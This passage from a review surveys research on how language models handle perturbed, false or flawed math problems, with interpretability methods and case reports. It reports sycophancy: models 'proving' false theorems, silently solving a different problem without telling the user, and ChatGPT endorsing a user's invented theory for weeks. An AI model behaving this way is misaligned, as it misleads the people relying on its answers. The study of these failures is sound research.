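A small edit can also change which method works without changing what any symbol means. Suppose, as an invented example, that a problem asks for the smallest value of x + 1/x for positive x. A standard inequality proves that the answer is 2, which occurs when x = 1. If the problem instead requires x to be at least 2, the inequality is still true, but x can no longer be 1, and the smallest value is 2.5. A model that recites the familiar solution will wrongly answer 2.

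Huang, Guo and colleagues created *MATH-Perturb* (2025) from 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection. They edited each problem to make a simple version, which the original method still solves, and a hard version, which it doesn't. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points on the hard versions. The researchers worry that models apply learned methods without checking that they fit the problem.

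The size of the drop can't confirm this, because a problem altered so that the standard method fails is usually harder too. GSM-Symbolic has the same limitation, since adding conditions to word problems can also make them harder. Counting the wrong answers that would have been right for the original problem, like the 2 in the example above, would give better evidence, because a model that failed only because the problem was harder would also give many other wrong answers.

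### False theorems offered for proof

Some researchers alter a theorem to make it false and then ask a model to prove it, so any proof it gives must be wrong. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, did this with problems from high-school competitions held in 2025. GPT-5-mini used the official solution to write a false but plausible version of each problem. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined the wording and removed versions that were meaningless or too easy to recognise as false, which left 504.

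One original problem gives six points, the corners of a 10-by-10 square and two points inside it. The task is to find the difference between the largest and smallest area of a hexagon with those points as vertices. In the altered version, the task is to prove that the difference is 40, when it is actually 44.

Petrov and colleagues sorted the replies into four groups:

- **Ideal.** The model shows that the statement is false and recovers the original theorem.
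- **Corrected.** It recovers the original theorem but doesn't disprove the false one.
- **Detected.** It recognizes that the statement is false but doesn't recover the original.
- **Sycophant.** It misses the flaw and "proves" the false statement.

GPT-5-mini also sorted the replies, by majority vote over three attempts, and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250 replies. The table gives the share of "Sycophant" replies. The last two columns cover only the 321 problems that originally asked for a proof, split by whether the model had proved the true version.

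| Model | All problems (%) | Could prove the original (%) | Could not prove the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0 | 21.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| Grok 4 | 43.4 | 41.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 46.6 | 37.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1 | 55.6 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 70.9 |

Most models accepted false statements much more often when they couldn't prove the original theorem. Part of the failure is therefore ordinary mathematical weakness, since a model that can't prove the true theorem will often be unable to see what is wrong with the false one. But even when GPT-5 had proved the true version, it still wrote a proof of the false one about one time in five, and being able to prove the original made hardly any difference for GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4. A small model graded the proofs of the original theorems, and its errors would make the comparison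 somewhat less reliable.

This setting is much milder than the adversarial arithmetic of 2023, in which another model argued for the wrong answer, because the prompt only assumes that the statement is true. Petrov and colleagues also asked a model to propose a theorem, replaced its reply with a false theorem from the benchmark, and then asked it to prove "its" theorem. This raised the rate at which models accepted false statements by up to 15.6 points.

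Petrov and colleagues count the "Corrected" replies as successes, and a sound proof that the hexagon difference is 44 is better than a bogus proof that it is 40. But a model that proves the original statement without saying so has replaced the user's problem with a more familiar one, which is the same behaviour that counts as failure in the redefinition tests. A user who doesn't notice the switch may go on believing that the difference is 40.

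### Impossible sums and missing facts

Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, made minimal edits to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two competitions to make them flawed, and checked each result by hand. This produced 1,129 flawed problems, each paired with its sound original. The most common flaws were false assumptions and contradictory conditions.

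In the main example, Zaid earns $6,000. He spends two-thirds of it on rent, leaving $2,000. He then donates a quarter of that, leaving $1,500, and gives his daughter $700, leaving $800. The flawed version changes the donation to three-quarters, which leaves him only $500, so he can't give his daughter $700.

A model without special training for reasoning gave minus $200 as the amount Zaid has left. A reasoning model reached the same number, but its output went on with doubts about that answer, an apology, another attempt and doubts about that attempt. Ma and colleagues omitted 14,188 tokens of this from the printed reply. By the definition used for other perturbations, the first reply is a wrong answer and the second is a coherence failure.

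(One can defend minus $200 as a debt. The problem never mentions borrowing, though, and a good reply would at least remark on the overdraft.)

Ma and colleagues gave a reply 1 point if it identified and explained the flaw, half a point for a partial or vague diagnosis, and 0 otherwise. They tested 19 models, the newest from 2025.

| Model | Accuracy on sound problems (%) | Score on flawed problems (%) |
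|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-Reasoning | 94.2 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95.9 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.5 | 59.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4 | 26.7 |

They also recalculated each model's score using only the flawed problems whose original versions it could solve. The scores changed little. GPT-4o's rose from 60.7% to 62.4%, so a lack of mathematical skill doesn't explain the failures on these mostly easy problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has extra training in mathematics, solved more of the sound problems than GPT-4o but detected less than half as many of the flaws. One weakness of the study is that DeepSeek V3 graded all the replies. It scored only 59.4% on the same test, so it may have missed some of the flaws when grading.

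Reasoning models did best in that study but mostly did badly in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed a necessary fact from problems, such as the number of candles per box in the candle problem, so that the problems no longer had a single answer. The table shows the results on 582 GSM8K problems.

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, missing premise | Declined or asked for the missing fact (%) |
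|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |

The three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and R1, wrote two to four times as much when a fact was missing, while the other two wrote slightly less. Fan and colleagues conclude that training for long reasoning makes models worse at recognizing such problems, but o1 doesn't fit this pattern, since it recognized them most often of all the models on this set. None of the five models in the table objected to more than 1.4% of the complete problems, so those that objected to incomplete problems weren't objecting indiscriminately.

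DeepSeek R1 did much better than GPT-4o on Ma and colleagues' flawed problems, but much worse here. The most likely reason is that the flaws are of different kinds. A contradiction tends to appear during the calculation, as when Zaid's balance turns negative, so a model that works longer has more chances to notice it. When a number is missing, the model can assume that each box holds, say, ten candles, and finish the calculation without meeting a contradiction.

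Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often noticed the gap early but did not commit to that judgement. The models went back to the question, guessed at what the user might have meant and eventually gave an answer. Fan and colleagues count such a reply as a failure, whereas Ma and colleagues' scheme allows half a point for a partial diagnosis.

In an extreme case, the whole prompt was "What is the value of a?" DeepSeek R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes and answered 2. On 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b), it declined to answer only 6% of the time. It declined 84.3% of the time when the question was unrelated to the story, as when a story about cookies ended with a question about pencils. Formulas are a slightly unfair test, however, because a mathematician might reasonably give ln(a + b) itself as the answer.

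### Measuring repetitive replies

Ma and colleagues used three measures to show that long replies to flawed problems really do deteriorate. They counted phrases such as "rethink", counted repeated runs of ten tokens, and calculated how varied the vocabulary was. The last of these is a normalized entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and H_norm = H / log₂ T

Here pᵢ is token *i*'s share of the reply, and T is the number of tokens in the reply. H_norm is 1 if every token is different and 0 if the whole reply is one token repeated. In reasoning models, H_norm fell by 0.1 to 0.15 on average when the problem was flawed, which Ma and colleagues interpret as a collapse into repetition.

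But H_norm also falls when a reply gets longer. All writers reuse common words, so H eventually grows very little, while log₂ T keeps increasing. If H stays at 7 bits, H_norm is 7/10 = 0.7 for a reply of 1,024 tokens and 7/14 = 0.5 for one of 16,384 tokens, with no change in style. The two counts have the same problem, since any phrase has more chances to recur in a longer reply. All three results could therefore follow largely from the length of the replies. Comparing the first thousand tokens of each reply would have been fairer. The looping in Zaid's case is obvious without these measures.

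### Flawed problems written by mathematicians

In the tests so far, someone broke a sound problem on purpose, and real mistakes may be harder to spot. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected new problems from mathematicians and students for a South Korean government project, and rejected some because they contained contradictions, lacked assumptions or had no unique answer. They turned 99 of the rejected problems into a test. A model passes only if it explains what is wrong with the problem. It fails if it gives a definite answer as though the problem were sound, or if it declines without discussing the mathematics.

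Each of 11 models tried every problem three times. The table compares the flawed problems with Soohak's 340 hardest sound ones.

| Model | Sound problems solved, average (%) | Flaws diagnosed, average (%) | Flaws diagnosed at least once in three tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 9.6 | 49.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3 | 43.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 43.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
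| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Son and colleagues stress that no model averaged above 50%, but GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, diagnosed nearly three-quarters of the flaws at least once. It could evidently detect many flaws that it did not report consistently. The ranking for solving problems is also very different, with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in the lead and GLM-5 near the bottom.

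Extra computation helped the models solve problems but did not clearly help them reject flawed ones. With higher reasoning effort and a token limit five times as large, GPT-OSS-120B solved 29.7% of the sound problems at least once in three tries, up from 18.5%. The share of flawed problems it rejected at least once in three tries fell from 60.6% to 55.6%, but this is a difference of only five problems and could easily be chance.

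The evidence that larger models do better is mixed. Within the standard Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model diagnosed 5 of the 99 flaws in three tries, the 14-billion model 21 and the 32-billion model 28. But the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, diagnosed 11, and a later 235-billion model with different training diagnosed only 5. Son and colleagues do not settle what causes these differences. Training seems a more likely cause than size, because the largest Qwen model did so badly.

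A score below 50% is hard to judge because there is no human score to compare it with. Son and colleagues tested five teams of people on other parts of the benchmark, but not on the flawed problems. The people who wrote those problems also missed the flaws, or they would not have submitted the problems. People are therefore much more likely to miss a subtle gap in a research-level question than to subtract 60 candles from 48.

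Readers also overlook some flaws for good reason. One of Soohak's sound problems, as printed in the paper, defines a quantity c(M) and then asks for d, which it never defines. A mathematician would assume a misprint and calculate c. Under the rules for flawed problems, read strictly, the correct reply would be that the question has no answer as written. A model has to decide whether such a flaw is a misprint or a real gap, and a test that contains only real gaps gives no credit for sensible repairs.

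### Models that know a problem may be flawed

One objection to all these tests is that the prompt implies that an answer exists. "Show that the difference is 40" is a request for a proof, and a student who saw it in an exam would rarely ask whether it is true. On this view, the models are following the request, and the remedy is to tell them that the problem could be wrong. Son and colleagues don't describe such a warning in their test, but other researchers tried one.

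Petrov and colleagues told the models to check that a statement was correct before trying to prove it. All the models improved, DeepSeek-V3.1 the most. Its rate of false proofs fell by 34.1 percentage points, from 70.2% to about 36%. However, most of the gains came from "Corrected" replies, in which the model solved the intended problem without telling the user about the error.

Ma and colleagues added the sentence "Please solve these problems with criticism" to the prompt. This vague instruction raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on flawed problems from 43.6% to 66.9%, higher than the much larger DeepSeek V3 scored without it. A small version of DeepSeek R1 improved less, from 63.1% to 69.5%. Accuracy on sound problems fell slightly, by 1.4 points for Qwen and 2.1 for the R1 model.

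The objection therefore has a lot of truth in it. If one sentence can prevent a large share of the failures, the models had at least some of the necessary ability and weren't using it. Ma and colleagues found further support when they asked models whether phrases from their problems, such as "the voting result is -20 votes", made sense. General-purpose and reasoning models typically did well. Models specialized in mathematics did noticeably worse, so missing knowledge may partly explain why some of them failed.

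But many failures remained despite the warnings. DeepSeek-V3.1 still claimed to prove more than a third of the false theorems after Petrov and colleagues told it to check them. Users also seldom add a warning, because those who suspect a mistake in their problem have usually already found it.

More lasting remedies have had modest effects. Petrov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 13,000 examples, most of them good replies to false statements, and its rate of false proofs fell from 55.6% to 51.0%. Having the model repeatedly check and revise its own solution lowered the rate more, to 43.1%. Choosing among 16 replies by the model's stated confidence made little difference.

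### The cost of suspicion

A model that objected to every problem would get a perfect score on a test made up of flawed ones, so a high score can reflect either good judgement or a general habit of objecting. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) show in *Euston* how large the difference can be. They used BrokenArXiv, a benchmark of false statements made by corrupting theorems from recent research papers. They trained Euston, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 3,026 matched pairs to tell true statements from false ones.

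BrokenArXiv has two official protocols, called "sycophancy" and "disprove". On 61 false statements, the untrained model scored 14.6% under "sycophancy" and 40.4% under "disprove", while Euston scored 19.5% and 86.9%. Judging by the names, "disprove" seems to make it much clearer that a statement may be wrong. If so, the gap between the protocols is another sign of how much the request affects the score.

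Cheng and colleagues warn against taking the 86.9% at face value. On a balanced set of 200 true and 200 false statements, the results were:

| Model | False statements rejected (%) | True statements rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 | 38.5 |
| Euston | 79.0 | 51.5 |

Before training, the model rejected true and false statements equally often, so its verdicts were uninformative. It also failed to reach a verdict within the token limit on 38% of the statements. Training gave it some ability to tell true statements from false ones, but also made it more likely to reject both kinds. After training, it rejected about half of the true statements.

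This would make Euston nearly useless for checking real papers, where most statements are true. If 5 statements in 100 are false, it would reject about 4 of them and about 49 of the 95 true ones, so only one rejection in 13 would be right.

Euston is a small model, and a frontier model would probably do much better. But the same check would be worth making on Soohak. GLM-5 diagnosed the most flaws and solved few of the hardest sound problems, and Son and colleagues don't report how often any model wrongly called a sound problem flawed. Without that figure, it isn't clear whether GLM-5 was the best of the 11 models at recognizing flawed problems or just the most likely to call any problem flawed.

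## Evidence from inside the models, and the explanations it supports

To find out why a framing leads to a wrong answer, researchers can record a model's intermediate calculations and change them to see whether the answer changes. These methods require open-weight models, and most work so far uses small ones with at most 8 billion parameters. Outsiders can study only the behaviour of the frontier models of 2026.

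### Three tools for looking inside a model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, about 30 in the small models discussed here. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer updates. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token's numbers separately. The layer adds both results to the hidden state:

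hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + MLPₗ

After the last layer, a matrix W converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies this final step early, to the hidden state at layer *l*:

pₗ = softmax(W hₗ)

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. On the candle problem, the leading answer might be 48 at layer 15 and 33 at layer 25. But training fits W to the output of the last layer, so readings from early layers can be misleading.

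Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, pairs the prompt "The number of a's in apple is" with the same prompt about "ada". The correct answers are 1 and 2. If copying one hidden state from the apple run into the ada run changes the answer from 2 to 1, that hidden state must have affected the count. The logit lens can't show this, because it reads hidden states without changing them.

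Ablation switches off part of the model, usually by setting its output to zero. If a wrong answer then becomes right, that part may have contributed to the error.

Both interventions need a control, because a model that is close to choosing a different answer may switch after almost any disturbance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) included a control in its tests on 32 word problems that inserted randomly generated numbers in place of real activations. If the random numbers have the same effect as the real activations, the effect is not evidence of what the real activations contained.

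### Tracing failures caused by small rewordings

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used all three tools to study why small rewordings change a model's answer. They paired 677 GSM8K problems with reworded versions, changing the names in 341 pairs and the number format in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, always taking the most probable next token. A "flip" is a pair in which the model solves the original but not the reworded version.

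The flip rates are surprisingly high. Mistral's was 63.1% after changes of number format, whereas even the small models in *MathRobust-LV* lost only about ten points of accuracy when the whole story changed. A flip rate, unlike an accuracy drop, ignores answers that go from wrong to right, but this can hardly explain such a large difference. The rates are shares of all pairs, so Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the original problems in that group, but Williamson and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 48.3% for a Mistral-7B model on GSM8K.

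A different version of the model, a better prompt or the marking could explain this. A model that reads "5 dollars" might write its final answer as "18 dollars" instead of "18", and a strict marking program would reject it. If many flips arose this way, the internal analysis would trace a difference in format rather than a failure of reasoning.

Han and colleagues next used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the two versions had different leading tokens. In flipped pairs, this happened about two layers earlier on average than in stable ones. They also measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities were at each layer. This distance, Δₗ, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two sets are identical. From it they calculated a new measure, the Cascading Amplification Index:

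CAI = (1 / (L − l₀)) × Σ 1[Δₗ₊₁ > Δₗ], summed from l = l₀ to L − 1

Here L is the number of layers and l₀ is the first layer where the leading tokens differ. The bracket is 1 if the distance grew from one layer to the next and 0 otherwise, so CAI is the share of steps after l₀ in which the distance grew. If the versions first differ at layer 12 of 32 and the distance grows in 13 of the 20 remaining steps, CAI is 0.65.

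| Measure | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips after name changes (%) | 27.3 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| Flips after number-format changes (%) | 63.1 | 43.8 | 39.6 |
| Average CAI, flipped pairs | 0.616 | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| Average CAI, stable pairs | 0.545 | 0.511 | 0.472 |
| Failures fixed by patching, out of 60 | 3 | 43 | 0 |
| Failures fixed by the best repair (%) | 5.2 | 12.2 | 7.2 |

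The CAI differences are statistically significant but small. A randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher CAI than a randomly chosen stable pair 68% of the time in Mistral, 59% in Llama and 56% in Qwen, compared with 50% by chance. The index also counts a tiny increase in distance as much as a huge one. In Qwen's flipped pairs, the distance grew in only half of the steps, although the paper describes a cascade in which small differences keep growing.

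For patching, the researchers took the first 60 flips of each model and copied hidden states from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. From the results, they defined three classes of failure:

- **Localized.** Patching fixes more than half of the failures. Llama is the only example.
- **Distributed.** Patching fixes fewer than a tenth, and switching off attention fixes more than switching off MLPs. This is Mistral.
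- **Entangled.** Patching again fixes fewer than a tenth, but switching off MLPs fixes more. This is Qwen.

The contrast between 43 fixes and none may have a technical cause. Replacing the hidden states of all the changed words at a very early layer has nearly the same effect as giving the model the original problem, so patching there should fix most failures in any model, yet it fixed none of Qwen's. One possible cause is that "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens, so the later words no longer line up between the runs. The letter-counting study designed its prompts to keep such positions aligned.

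The distinction between distributed and entangled failures is even less certain. Switching off attention fixed 27 of Mistral's 60 failures, and switching off MLPs fixed 21. For Qwen, switching off attention fixed 24 and switching off MLPs fixed 29. These differences of five or six problems could easily be due to chance.

A failure also counted as fixed if switching off any single layer's component gave the right answer. With 32 layers, a 2% chance of success at each would be enough for 48% of failures to count as fixed, since 1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48. For Mistral, 45% were fixed by switching off attention and 35% by switching off MLPs. Without a random control, these ablations don't show that the components caused the errors.

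Finally, Han and colleagues tried to repair the failures. One method corrected the hidden states by the average difference between the original and reworded versions, and another retrained a few selected layers. The best method fixed 27 of 222 failures in Llama, 14 of 195 in Qwen and 16 of 305 in Mistral. They conclude that their classes predict how hard a failure is to repair. But each class contains only one model, and the gap between Llama and Qwen is not significant (p ≈ 0.08). The counts also cover only problems that the model had failed, so even a random disturbance could only improve the results. Despite this, about seven in eight of Llama's supposedly localized failures remained.

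Han and colleagues note that they analysed only the position of the answer token. If a model writes out its working, it may make the mistake many steps earlier, and the hidden states at the answer token will merely reflect that mistake.

### Attention spent on earlier problems

Attention gives every earlier token a score *s* and divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens:

weight on token i = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

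Attention dilution is the spread of a model's attention onto earlier, irrelevant text while it works on the current problem. Attention weights have a fixed total, so extra text always takes some weight away from the relevant tokens. How much it takes depends on the attention scores. If the relevant token has a score of 8, adding a thousand tokens with a score of 0 leaves it with 75% of the weight. Adding just two tokens with a score of 8 instead would leave it with a third.

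In the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, Golikov and colleagues tested dilution separately from the work of decoding their 13 transformations. They put several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt, told the model the problems were unrelated, and scored only the last one. All five open-weight models, which have 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem after solving others first. The frontier models held up better, but the researchers tested them only with one problem and with four because of the cost.

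To see where the attention went, they divided the text into three regions: the instructions, the earlier problems with their solutions, and the current problem with its solution. For each token *t* of the current solution, they added up the attention paid to a region R:

μ_R(t) = Σ A(t, j), summed over all tokens j in R

A(t, j) is the weight that token *t* gives to token *j*. They then averaged this attention mass over all T tokens of the current problem and over the H attention heads that work in parallel in each layer:

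average μ_R = (1 / (H × T)) × Σ μ_R(t), summed over all heads and all T tokens

With three earlier problems in the prompt, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers went to those problems. Up to 32.9% went to the instructions, because of a common effect called an attention sink, in which the start of the text receives spare attention. The measurements cover selected problems and only models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, because the two larger models needed too much memory. Golikov and colleagues conclude that earlier reasoning interferes with later reasoning, and they suggest designing models that can clear their working between steps.

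However, the first three problems and their solutions received only 10% to 16.5% of the attention, far less than their share of the text. If all four problems and their solutions are equally long, the first three make up about 86% of the text that the model can look back at while it solves the fourth.

The experiment also doesn't show that attention to earlier problems caused the errors. The model may look back at earlier text because it is already stuck. Solution length could also explain both, since long solutions may spread attention and contain more mistakes. The output limit is another possible factor, because the model had to fit all its solutions into 128,000 tokens. A first step would be to compare attention in correct and incorrect solutions. A causal test would be to block the model's attention to the earlier problems and check whether accuracy recovers.

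In a related test, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between a problem's facts and its question, then masked them so that the model could not attend to them. Accuracy still fell, even though masked tokens cannot dilute the model's attention to the rest of the prompt. They conclude that length itself is harmful. In a separate test, 30,000 spaces lowered GPT-4o's GSM8K accuracy by 7.0 points and Claude 3.5's by 6.0, but raised Gemini's by 6.2.

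Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that masking itself harms performance. Masked tokens still count toward each word's position, so they leave a long gap of a kind that never occurs in training. Liu asked small models to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score barely fell when the filler was visible but dropped 46 points when it was masked. Masking is therefore a poor way to test for dilution.

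Liu also measured attention on the relevant sentence in 126,473 trials. Attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much worse each model did than on a short text, while text length explained at most 8%. Most of this relationship came from texts that gave a second code for the same river. Nothing indicated which code to report, so the question was ill-posed. Unsurprisingly, the model tended to report the code it attended to most. Without a second code, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. Liu describes the evidence as predictive, not causal.

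### Swapping the written working between runs

A simpler intervention works on the chain of thought itself. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, searched for short pieces of text that made a model fail when placed before a problem. They then exchanged the working between the clean and disturbed versions of each problem. These are the results for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model:

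| Question | Working | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | From the clean question | 70.67 |
| Clean | From the disturbed question | 35.33 |
| Disturbed | From the disturbed question | 32.33 |
| Disturbed | From the clean question | 70.33 |

The harmful text did nearly all its damage by making the written working worse. When given good working, the model answered as well as usual, even with the harmful text still in the prompt. That working may contain the final result, which the model could copy, but the failure still occurs in the working rather than in stating the answer.

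The study is mainly about latent reasoning models, which do their intermediate reasoning in a few lists of numbers instead of words. In one such model, CoLaR, swapping in the disturbed reasoning lowered accuracy on clean questions from 27.33% to 1.00%. The same swap made almost no difference in another, RoT, so RoT's answers evidently depended little on its supposed reasoning.

Numbers were especially harmful in these models. The best three-token attacks reduced the accuracy on GSM8K of CODI, a latent model, from 56% to 7.78%. When the researchers banned numbers from the attacks, accuracy fell only to 26%. This matches what Sun and colleagues found with irrelevant sentences.

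### What the competing explanations predict

Researchers have proposed several causes of framing failures. More than one can be true, but they predict different patterns of error.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training on word probability | Models fail more when the task or the correct answer is rare in ordinary text, even if it is no harder |
| Tokenization | Models fail more when a task depends on single letters or digits |
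| Memorized test problems | Models do well on published problems and much worse on new problems of the same kind |
| Weak binding of values to objects | Models attach the right numbers to the wrong things, especially when the things are similar |
| Arithmetic by narrow heuristics | Errors depend on the particular numbers, whatever the wording |

The word-probability explanation has the most systematic behavioural evidence. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better on common tasks and with likely answers, even when probability is irrelevant to the task. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 correctly calculated (9/5)x + 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, 33% of the time. It never got (7/5)x + 31 right, although the calculation is about equally hard.

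Simple ciphers gave an even clearer result. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences in which every letter had moved one place in the alphabet and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. Shifts of one and three are common in online text, while a shift of two is rare. Accuracy also depended on how likely the decoded sentence was. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 was correct 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

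GPT-4 scored 80% when sorting into alphabetical order and 32% when sorting into reverse alphabetical order. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. When GPT-4 sorted numbers, it scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, which are mentioned about equally often. A general difficulty with reversing things would have affected number sorting too.

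*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. The model's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by having the model sort words that all began with *i*. Even when accuracy barely differed, a rare task could take far more tokens, as it did when the model formed acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9% accuracy) instead of the first (100%).

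This explanation fits semantic overrides well, since a symbol's usual meaning is far more common in training text than its new one. It also predicts that new names do little harm, because a sentence about Tomas is as ordinary as one about Mira. But the evidence for it is only behavioural. The frequency counts come from public collections of web text that only approximate the models' training data, and none of these studies varied how often a model saw a task and measured the effect.

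Golikov and colleagues attribute open-weight models' failures on text broken into single letters to tokenization. Their evidence is again behavioural, and simple copying errors could produce the same failures. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* attributes letter-counting errors partly to a later stage, in which the model suppresses information it encoded in earlier layers. If so, tokenization can't be the only reason models miscount letters.

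Weak binding means losing track of which value belongs to which object, such as confusing Mira's 15 candles with Tomas's nine melons. Liu's experiment is the closest test here, and it counts against this explanation for simple cases. Many of the texts contained several codes, each for a different noun. As long as no noun had two codes, models with only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters gave the right code 97% to 100% of the time. The models only had to look up fixed codes, so binding could still fail in word problems, where objects change hands and values change.

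### Teaching models false arithmetic

*Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with 3 to 8 billion parameters only recall memorized problems. The researchers trained the models on about 3,000 arithmetic expressions that followed a false rule, then gave them word problems. If the models only recalled memorized problems, this training should not change how they answer. The training contained no word problems, and the models could not have memorized answers that fit the false rule earlier, because ordinary text doesn't follow such rules.

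In one version, 2 stood for one, 3 for two, and so on, which made 2 + 3 = 4 correct. The models scored over 90% on new expressions and generally over 80% on word problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out a weakness in this version, since a model could translate the digits, do ordinary arithmetic and translate the result back.

They therefore also changed the operations, for example by redefining addition as a + b + 3, so that 4 + 6 = 13. A farmer who has 4 cows and buys 6 more should then have 13. To answer without writing any steps, the model has to connect the story with addition and apply the new rule. The models largely succeeded, but they did worse with harder rules, especially the small models. When a + b meant a² + b, Llama-3.1-8B scored 20 points lower on word problems than on expressions, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 62 points lower.

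This is causal evidence against pure memorization, because the researchers changed the arithmetic and the answers to word problems changed too. The same calculation must serve both kinds of problem. The result doesn't show that the models understand the stories deeply. The test problems came from a few templates, so a model could treat "buys more" as a cue to add, much as the models in the GSM-NoOp tests treated "discount" as a cue to multiply. Chen, Wang and colleagues concede that some memorization probably remains, and leaked test problems could still inflate scores on the original problems in other experiments.

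A further test suggests that the shared calculation takes place in the later layers. When the researchers kept these layers of a 4-billion-parameter model fixed during training, the model still learned the false expressions but applied them much less to word problems. The gap eventually reached 80 points. This agrees fairly well with *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025), which used activation patching to trace how a model solves simple word problems. The model identified the operation at around layers 13 and 14, moved the numbers into place at layers 15 and 16, and began to calculate at around layer 18.

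*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules instead of one general method. It sorted neurons (single units within an MLP) by the results they promote. One neuron in layer 30, for example, promotes results from 4 to 6 and certain patterns of digits. If a model has to combine many such rules to produce an answer, it could be right for some numbers and wrong for others of similar difficulty. Switching off the neurons for one range of results should then impair sums that fall in that range and leave other sums intact.

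A model could therefore pick the right operation by a fairly abstract process and still calculate unreliably. This would fit the re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic. In that study, writing code removed most of Phi-2's accuracy drop, and larger numbers explained part of the drop in some models.

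## Case reports of lost coherence in training and in use

Some failures appear outside experiments, during training or ordinary use. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the right answer to a geometry problem but kept writing a different one. ChatGPT spent three weeks endorsing a mathematical theory it had helped a user invent.

### A right calculation with a wrong answer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model, includes excerpts from a training transcript. The problem asks for the area S of a triangle XYZ. The model reaches −(1/2)S = −12 and first writes S = 48. It then correctly calculates S = 24, but gives 48 cm² as its final answer.

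The model's text acknowledges the mistake but keeps repeating it. It contains the words "I keep writing 48 by accident" and a suggestion that a demon has possessed the model, and it switches between 24 and 48 several more times. The reply ends by correctly deriving S = 24 and then giving the area as 48. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing and had already seen it in Claude Opus 4.5.

The apparent trigger was a faulty training label, not an odd framing. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems, a program rewards answers that match stored ones (the labels), and rewarded answers become more likely. The label for this problem was 48, so training rewarded the wrong answer. Since 48 is twice the correct area, the model may have occasionally given it by mistake, for example by forgetting to halve base times height. Rewarding those mistakes would teach the model to answer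 48 without teaching it any reasoning that leads to that answer.

Anthropic looked inside the model for signs of a memorized answer, using two tools:

- An attribution graph estimates which internal features contributed to an output. (A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers have matched with some concept or behaviour.) The graph traced the answer back to a "say 48" feature, which was active while the model was still reading the problem.
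- An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. For a token in the problem statement, it produced descriptions such as "the standard answer is 48".

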